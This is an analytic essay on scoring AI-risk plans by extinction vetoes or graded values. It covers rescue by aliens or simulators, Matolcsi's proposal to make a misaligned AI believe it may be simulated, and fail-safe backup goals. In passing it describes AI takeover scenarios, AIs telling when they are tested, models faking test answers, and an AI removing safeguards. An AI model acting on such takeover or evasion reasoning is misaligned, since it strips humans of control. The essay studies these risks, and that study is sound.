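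Other guesses are similar or longer. In a discussion of *Plan E for AI Doom*, one participant suggested that a signal from Earth might take 0.2 to 1 billion years to reach the expanding frontier of the nearest alien civilisation. Another guessed that current technology could send a message at most a million light-years, so humanity probably can't improve its chances much by calling for help.

The reasoning behind these distances is speculative too. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* uses a related model of expanding civilisations to argue that a superintelligent AI would expect to meet others like itself, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The paper states that the model relies heavily on contested ways of reasoning from the fact that we exist when we do. If the argument is wrong, aliens could be closer, or there could be none within reach.

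A sale would still be possible after a long wait, because an AI could copy the scans whenever the old storage wore out. One reader estimated that an AI could remove a 2% risk to its own survival by preserving humans. Half of that risk came from aliens, with a 10% chance of meeting them and a 10% chance that they would care. The other half came from the possibility of being in a simulation, using the same two figures. Removing that risk would be worth the effort, since preserving humans would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

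### Bargains with distant civilisations and simulators

Some people hope that a civilisation the AI will never meet could help through acausal trade, in which two sides cooperate without communicating because each can predict what the other would do. A human civilisation that had solved alignment might give an AI some of what it wants, on the condition that AIs like it spare their own humans in the worlds where alignment failed.

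Greenblatt compares this to insurance. In Soares's summary of the idea, humanity would, in worlds where it survives, spend a millionth of its resources in order to receive a trillionth in worlds where it would otherwise die. Even if only one in a thousand such civilisations survived, and distance and other losses reduced what they spent to a thousandth, humanity would still receive a trillionth of the universe (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²). That is 400 million of the roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach.

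Soares expects the real payment to be much smaller. The members of the insurance pool might nearly all fail together, like households insuring one another against the same flood. The AI would also compare the pool's offer with others, and a civilisation that wants happy people can create them at home without paying anyone. He argues that an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only if it expects to get more paperclips that way. He calculates that if humans were 75 coin tosses away from success, the survivors could hardly buy back a single star even if they gave up everything they had.

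Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies that these arguments miss the best version of the plan. He proposes that a future human civilisation with an aligned AI should simulate many societies that are about to lose control of their AI. If the simulated AI takes over but commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reward it with 10 real planets. If it harms people or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

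A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell whether its world is real or simulated. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is simulated. If *q* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, it can expect a net gain from sparing the Earth when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1 in 11 (about 9%).

Fooling an AI with today's technology is a different proposal. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, one of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers releasing an AI into one simulation after another until it doubts that it has reached the real world. It objects that current AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. Matolcsi agrees that humans couldn't fool a superintelligence now, but he finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could rule out simulators who control whole galaxies.

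Soares's strongest objection is that the simulators don't know which AI took over in the real failed world, so they have to guess from a huge range of possible histories, most of which never happen. If *N* bits of information separate their guesses from reality, he argues, a real AI should lower its estimate of the chance that it is simulated by a factor of about 2*ᴺ*. At 100 bits, the simulators would need around 10³⁰ simulations to compensate. Matolcsi thinks the simulated world doesn't have to match the real one so closely, as long as neither AI can tell which world it is in. They didn't settle this, and their views could give values of *q* that differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

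Matolcsi also lists ways his plan could fail. The AI might suspect so many kinds of simulators that it ignored all of them, or have goals too cruel for anyone to reward. It might kill billions in a hurry during the takeover, when winning matters far more to it than 10 planets. Delay could also lose the AI more than one planet. If aliens are 100 million light-years away, he estimates that each year of delay loses it at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, and he would raise the offer to make up for that.

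Matolcsi still considers the argument a strong case against putting the chance that AI will kill literally everyone above 80%. Even if he is right, the argument is mainly that the AI would spare people. The plan leads to something like a rescue only if the AI kills everyone physically but saves their minds and runs them in a virtual world. Matolcsi would give 2 planets for that outcome, provided the copies have experiences like ours, and 10 for leaving people unharmed.

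### Entering a rescue in the score

The expected value of a plan includes a term for rescue, *prS* in the earlier notation:

chance of extinction × chance of rescue given extinction × value of the rescued ending

Let a future without extinction be worth 1 and an extinction without rescue be worth 0. If the chance of extinction is 0.20, the chance of rescue after extinction is 0.10 and a rescued ending is worth 0.30, the possibility of rescue adds 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.006, to the expected value of the future, raising it from 0.800 to 0.806.

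Someone who treats the rescue as certain leaves out its 0.10 probability and adds 0.06 to the plan's score, ten times the correct amount. In 1,000 imagined runs of history, 200 end in extinction, and rescuers come in 20 of those. The mistaken calculation adds 0.30 for all 200 instead of only those 20. This error raises the plan's score more than cutting its chance of extinction from 20% to 15% would.

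This mistake is easy to make because a scenario can stipulate a rescue. In the branch with the brain scans, the rescue is certain, so the analyst is right to give that ending its full 0.30. But with these figures the branch has a probability of 0.02, not 0.20. The analyst's mistake is to give the rescued branch's score to all the extinction branches without a rescue.

The value of 0.30 also has to be an average over different kinds of rescue. Suppose that out of 100 extinctions, 6 lead to revived humans living as exhibits, worth 0.10, 3 to a modest free settlement worth 0.50, and 1 to a great civilisation worth 0.90. These 10 rescues average 0.30. An analyst who pictured only the great civilisation would value all 10 at 0.90 and add 0.018 instead of 0.006. For someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, even 0.30 is far too high if the revived humans get only a small pocket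 of alien territory.

The chance of rescue is the least certain of the three numbers. One participant in the discussions about insurance gave a 30% chance that such a trade would substantially save humanity if nothing cheaper did, while Soares expects the payments to be negligible. Averaging doesn't remove this uncertainty. If an analyst gives 90% probability to a 0.1% chance of rescue and 10% to a 50% chance, the average is about 5%, nearly all of it from the 50% estimate. Showing the result for each estimate is more informative. With the other figures unchanged, the term is 0.00006 if the chance of rescue is 0.1% and 0.03 if it is 50%.

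Double counting can inflate the score even if each number is reasonable. An analyst might count rescued humans as survivors and lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 18%. If the analyst then also adds 0.006 for rescue, the total is 0.826 instead of 0.806, because the rescued branches receive a full score for survival and another 0.30 for rescue.

An analyst can also count the same motive twice. Suppose that in 40 out of 100 takeovers, the AI expects to meet aliens who will pay for humans. It keeps people alive in 36 of those 40, and in the other 4 it kills everyone but keeps scans of them. In the remaining 60 takeovers, the AI doesn't expect a buyer, and in 36 of them it kills everyone and keeps no scans. Humans go extinct in 40 of the 100 takeovers, and scans exist in only 4 of those 40, so the chance of a rescue after extinction is at most 10%. An analyst who used 40%, the share of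 AIs that expect a buyer, would overstate that chance, because most of those AIs keep people alive and so don't cause an extinction.

An estimate of the average value of what follows extinction may already include the revived humans. If it does, the analyst must leave out the rescue term to avoid counting them twice. If the estimate covers only what the AI or the aliens do for themselves, the analyst can add the value of the revived humans' lives, but must not assign the same stars to both groups.

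## Where the scoring rules lead to different choices

Even when an analyst has counted every rescue correctly, the plan they recommend can depend entirely on the scoring rule. In this invented example, a company can afford one of three plans. Under plan A, it stores brain scans far from Earth. Under plan B, it spends the money on preventing extinction. Under plan C, it refuses to build any AI strong enough to rule over people, which makes permanent disempowerment much less likely but weakens the company's defence against other people's misaligned AIs.

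| Ending | Value | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans flourish | 1 | 50% | 55% | 62% |
| Humans survive, permanently disempowered | 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Extinction followed by rescue | *r* | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Extinction without rescue | 0 | 10% | 25% | 33% |

Here *r* is the value of a rescued ending, not the chance of a rescue. The next table shows each plan's score under each rule. Lower scores are better under the veto.

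| Scoring rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: lowest chance of extinction | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | B |
| Extinction scores zero, no credit for rescue | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | C |
| Graded, rescued ending worth 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 | C |
| Graded, rescued ending worth 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 | A |
| Only people alive today count | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | B |
| As for 0.6, and plan C's extinctions leave an AI successor worth 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.795 | C |

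The row for people alive today assumes that disempowered life is comfortable, worth 0.8 to those who live it, and that the rescuers don't bring back anyone who died. Scoring the plans by the log-odds of survival would give the same ranking as the veto, because the log-odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises.

The only reason plan A does well in one row is that the example assumes rescuers come after two-thirds of its extinctions, a far higher share than the evidence supports. If they came after a tenth of them, plan A would score below both other plans, reaching at most 0.57 even with a rescued ending valued as highly as flourishing.

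### Why the ranking changes

In 100 imagined runs of history, switching from plan B to plan A gives up 5 flourishing futures and adds 20 rescued ones, so plan A beats plan B when 20*r* is greater than 5, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.25. Plan A beats plan C only when *r* exceeds 0.45. It has 12 fewer flourishing futures than plan C, and its 15 additional disempowered futures are worth 3 flourishing ones, so the 20 rescued futures must make up the remaining 9.

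Switching from plan B to plan C turns 15 disempowered futures into 7 flourishing ones and 8 extinctions. If disempowered survival is valued at 0.2, the company gives up 3 units of value and gains 7. If it is valued above 7/15, or about 0.47, the switch reduces total value. Someone who thinks people could live quite well under a permanent AI ruler should therefore prefer plan B to plan C, even without a veto.

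| Value of disempowered survival | Plan A, no credit for rescue | Plan B | Plan C | Plan A is best if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.645 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.35 |

Plans A and B are equally likely to end in disempowerment, so the value assigned to disempowerment never changes their order. It does affect how they compare with plan C, which mostly avoids disempowerment. If disempowerment is scored at −1, as bad as a flourishing future is good, plan A can beat plan C only if being killed and rescued is better than never having been killed.

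A score of −1 would suit a future of mass torment. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that such futures are comparable in severity to extinction. An analyst who thinks disempowerment would mean mass torment should welcome a change to plan B that killed everyone in its disempowered branches, because it would raise the score from 0.35 to 0.55, even though it would also raise the chance of extinction from 25% to 45%. Under the veto, plan B remains the best of the original three, although it is four times as likely as plan C to end in torment.

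If plan C's extinction branches leave an AI successor worth *s*, the plan scores 0.63 + 0.33*s*. When *s* is above a third, plan C beats plan A even if a rescued ending is as good as flourishing. If the successor causes more suffering than happiness, *s* is negative, and plan C falls behind plan B when *s* is below about −0.12.

The analyst needs a reason to expect a good successor only under plan C. If every unrescued extinction left a successor worth 0.5, plan B would rise to 0.715 and plan C would still be ahead at 0.795. But plan C gains more from successors only because it leads to extinction more often, so the analyst should examine the 0.5 value closely.

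### Veto or zero

The veto and the zero score both treat extinction as a complete failure, but the veto favours plan B and the zero score favours plan C. Plan C has 8 more extinctions in 100, and only under the zero score can its extra flourishing futures make up for them.

Taken literally, the veto can lead to very poor choices. Suppose a fourth plan has a 24.9% chance of extinction and otherwise ends in disempowerment. It beats plan B under the veto because its chance of extinction is 0.1 percentage points lower, even though its expected value is only about 0.15, compared with 0.59 for plan B.

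Scoring extinction at zero also has an uncomfortable consequence. If disempowered survival is worth 0.2, a planner should swap it for a gamble with a 21% chance of flourishing and a 79% chance that everyone dies. Jones's acceptable risk comes from a similar trade between extinction and better lives, but it starts from ordinary life today. The 79% figure above depends on a single guess about how bad disempowerment is, and the people living under the AI might strongly disagree with it.

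Setting a limit on the chance of extinction avoids the worst problems of the other two rules. With a limit of 30%, the analyst rules out plan C and then picks the more valuable of plans A and B, which is B unless *r* exceeds 0.25. A 35% limit allows all three plans, and a 20% limit allows none. But plan A's estimated risk is exactly 30%, so revising the estimate to 31% would rule it out however good its rescues were, even though nobody can estimate these risks to within a percentage point.

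The limit also depends on what counts as extinction. If the analyst counts only unrescued extinctions, plan A has a 10% risk and is chosen even under the strict veto.

Another way to limit gambling is to cap value. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and very happy people, with little suffering even among animals. Intuitively, it would be wrong to trade this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. With a cap on value, an analyst can reject that trade without a veto. But the cap doesn't affect the choice between plans B and C, because their values already lie between 0 and 1.

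The scoring rule also affects how much it matters whether an AI takeover kills everyone. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, writes that people should probably act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. Suppose a takeover has a 40% chance of happening, and that people flourish if it doesn't. The overall chance of extinction is then either 4% or 36%, and under a veto this ninefold difference would dominate any decision. If extinction scores 0, disempowered survival 0.2, and flourishing 1, the expected value only falls from 0.672 to 0.608.

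### When the choice of rule makes no difference

All the rules favour moving probability from unrescued extinction to flourishing. If the company could turn 5 of plan A's 10 unrescued extinctions into flourishing futures without making anything else worse, the plan's chance of extinction would fall to 25% and its value would rise by 0.05. Only someone who valued the AI successor at least as much as human flourishing could see no improvement in this.

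The choice is easy when one plan does at least as well on every ending that anyone cares about. The scoring rules favor different plans when a company has to accept a higher risk of extinction for a better future if humans survive, as in the switch from plan B to plan C, or when it improves what follows extinction instead of preventing extinction.

If the only possible endings were flourishing and unrescued extinction, the plan with the lowest chance of extinction would also have the highest chance of flourishing, so the veto and the expected value would always lead to the same choice. The more general condition for this agreement is that outcomes cluster near two extremes, which Forethought calls "Dichotomy" and Maxipok depends on.

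One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will keep improving until it reaches perhaps 90%. Forethought gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to be changed by it. Different groups might also divide up the future and use their shares very differently, which would produce many futures of middling value.

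Disempowered survival and rescue are also intermediate outcomes. Intermediate outcomes make up 40% of plan A, 20% of plan B and 5% of plan C, so an analyst who knew only each plan's chance of extinction would miss the most about plan A.

### Making failure less bad

The complete-failure rule gives a company no reason to improve the branches in which everyone dies. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that some people should work on those branches. He calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering an AI causes when people lose control of it.

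Gloor thinks it may be easier to make the future less terrible, by steering away from the worst outcomes, than to make it flourish. A flourishing future requires the right people to build the first superintelligent AI, describe good values, get those values into the AI, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Some of the worst outcomes could come from "near misses", in which careful people almost succeed. For example, an AI might fill the universe with human-like beings whose living conditions were meant to be good but are miserable because of a programming mistake. Under a rule based only on extinction, this could count as a success.

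An uncontrolled AI would be more likely to cause suffering as a side effect. It might run vast numbers of worker programs that can suffer, or simulate evolution in enough detail to include sentient animals. To limit the damage, Gloor suggests giving an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety criteria. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. Gloor also suggests testing early systems on "dummy goals", chosen so that the result would be tolerable if a system unexpectedly became far more powerful. Such a goal has to be easy to program but interesting enough to measure progress.

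*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which develops Gloor's proposal, compares such measures to a fire suppression system, which limits damage after a fire has started. The comparison is imperfect because an AI might remove any safeguard that got in the way of its goal. The post suggests combining the main goal and the backup into one conditional goal, so that the AI has less reason to resist the change. It warns that many, perhaps all, of its ideas may prove infeasible.

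It can even be unclear whether making an AI easier to satisfy would raise or lower the score. Gloor worries about AIs with goals that are easy to satisfy, such as protecting a single paperclip. Such an AI would have plenty of resources to spare for simulations that might contain suffering, whereas an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be reluctant to spend resources on anything else. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) lists the opposite preference as a candidate, because an AI that gains less and less from extra resources might get on better with humans or aliens, and so leave them better off. Gloor also notes that such AIs may be easier to compromise with.

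*Project Ideas* proposes studying how training shapes a language model's character, since it might be possible to remove spite from an AI even if nobody can make it fully obedient. As a last resort, a company could train several models and release the one that does best on tests, though the models might fake their answers. There is a little experimental evidence that training can make failures milder. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, reported that training made the remaining failures of some fairly small language models less harmful, although the models also became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model's behavior in a laboratory test is weak evidence of how a superintelligent AI would behave after taking over.

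Gloor considers fail-safe measures positive or at worst "unobjectionable" by almost anyone's values. That is plausible if they require no resources, but they can also change which plan scores highest. Suppose plan C's extinction branches would leave an AI that caused enough suffering to make them worth −0.2, while plan B's would leave nothing. Plan C then scores 0.564, below plan B's 0.59. If a fail-safe measure raises the value of plan C's extinction branches to zero, plan C scores 0.63 and overtakes plan B. The measure does some good, but it also leads the company to choose plan C, whose extinction risk is 8 percentage points higher than plan B's.

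### What each rule rewards

Under the complete-failure rule, readers can check a label without sharing the analyst's values. A branch in which everyone dies is a failure, even if wise aliens or happy machines exist afterward. The rule is also easier for rivals to agree on. The American and Chinese governments might both promise not to take actions that would kill everyone, even if they could never agree on what the far future should be like.

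The probabilities are harder to check than the labels. A company that wanted to make plan C look safer could report a 24% chance of extinction instead of 33%. It could also exploit the definition of extinction by having its AI keep 100 people alive in a bunker in every branch where it would otherwise have killed everyone. The chance of extinction would then fall to zero and the plan would pass the strictest veto, even though almost nothing would have improved for the other 8 billion people.

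Graded scoring gives a company almost no credit for the bunker but does give credit for fail-safe measures and stored scans. It also gives the company more numbers to adjust. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.2 takes a minute and adds 0.066 to plan C's score, and nobody can show that 0.2 is wrong. To gain as much by preventing extinction, the company would have to turn 6.6 in every 100 runs from extinction into flourishing, which might take years of research.

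An analyst can make this harder by fixing the values before seeing the plans, or by having someone with no stake in the result choose them. Publishing the value at which the ranking changes also helps. Readers can judge the claim "Plan A is best if a rescued ending is worth more than 0.45" for themselves, but they can't see the assumption behind a score of 0.66 for plan A.

### Reporting two figures

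Analysts can keep some benefits of both kinds of rule by reporting each plan's chance of extinction beside its graded value. The ranges below let *r* vary from 0 to 1 and assume that extinction under plan C leaves nothing of value.

| Plan | Chance of extinction | Graded value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| B | 25% | 0.59 |
| C | 33% | 0.63 |

If rescue earns no credit, plan A has a higher chance of extinction and a lower value than plan B, so anyone using these two figures can rule it out. The table shows that plan C's chance of extinction is 8 percentage points higher than plan B's and its expected value is 0.04 higher, so people will disagree about which is better depending on how much weight they give to avoiding extinction. If a company adopted a fail-safe measure, the graded value of its plan would rise but the chance of extinction would stay the same. If the company then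 switched from plan B to plan C because of the measure, readers would see the extra risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki give some support to this approach. They separate the probability of a catastrophe from the average loss if it happens, and point out that multiplying the two doesn't show what humanity's future is worth.

A formula from Forethought shows where a difference in value comes from. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we avoid it, with *b* marking the baseline and *x* the new plan. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the change in expected value is

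(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

The first part is the "existential impact" and the rest is the "trajectory impact". For the authoritarian world government that removes a 1% extinction risk, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. For a switch from plan B to plan C, if only extinction counts as the catastrophe, the existential impact is about −0.06 and the trajectory impact is about +0.10.

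To give credit for a rescue or a successor, the analyst needs a third part. Let *E* be the average value of what follows extinction. The existential impact becomes (*Pₓ* − *P_b*)(*K_b* − *E_b*), and the third part is (1 − *Pₓ*)(*Eₓ* − *E_b*). If a rescued ending is worth 0.5, switching from plan B to plan A changes the value by −0.04 through the chance of extinction, −0.01 through the quality of survival, and +0.10 through what follows extinction. Before accepting plan A's advantage, readers should know that all of it comes from what follows extinction.

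The average *E* can mislead on its own. Suppose the company improves plan A so that 10 of its 20 rescued extinctions become flourishing futures. The plan is plainly better, but the average value after extinction falls from 0.33 to 0.25 because the company has prevented some of the better extinctions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates of recovery can likewise change because the mix of remaining catastrophes has changed.

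The extinction figure should cover every cause. Convergence Analysis notes that the strategy that best reduces the risk from AI may not best reduce existential risk overall, since AI could help people deal with other dangers. The graded value also already counts the loss from extinction. If a committee subtracts a further penalty from plan C's 0.63 for its 33% risk, it is scoring extinction below zero and should make that explicit.

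If any ending might be worse than extinction, the report needs a third figure for the chance of that ending. With disempowered survival scored at −1, that chance would be 20% for plans A and B and 5% for plan C. An average can't show this, because enough flourishing futures can offset a considerable chance of torment. The number of deaths can also matter separately, because a takeover that leaves survivors could still kill billions, as Redwood Research notes.
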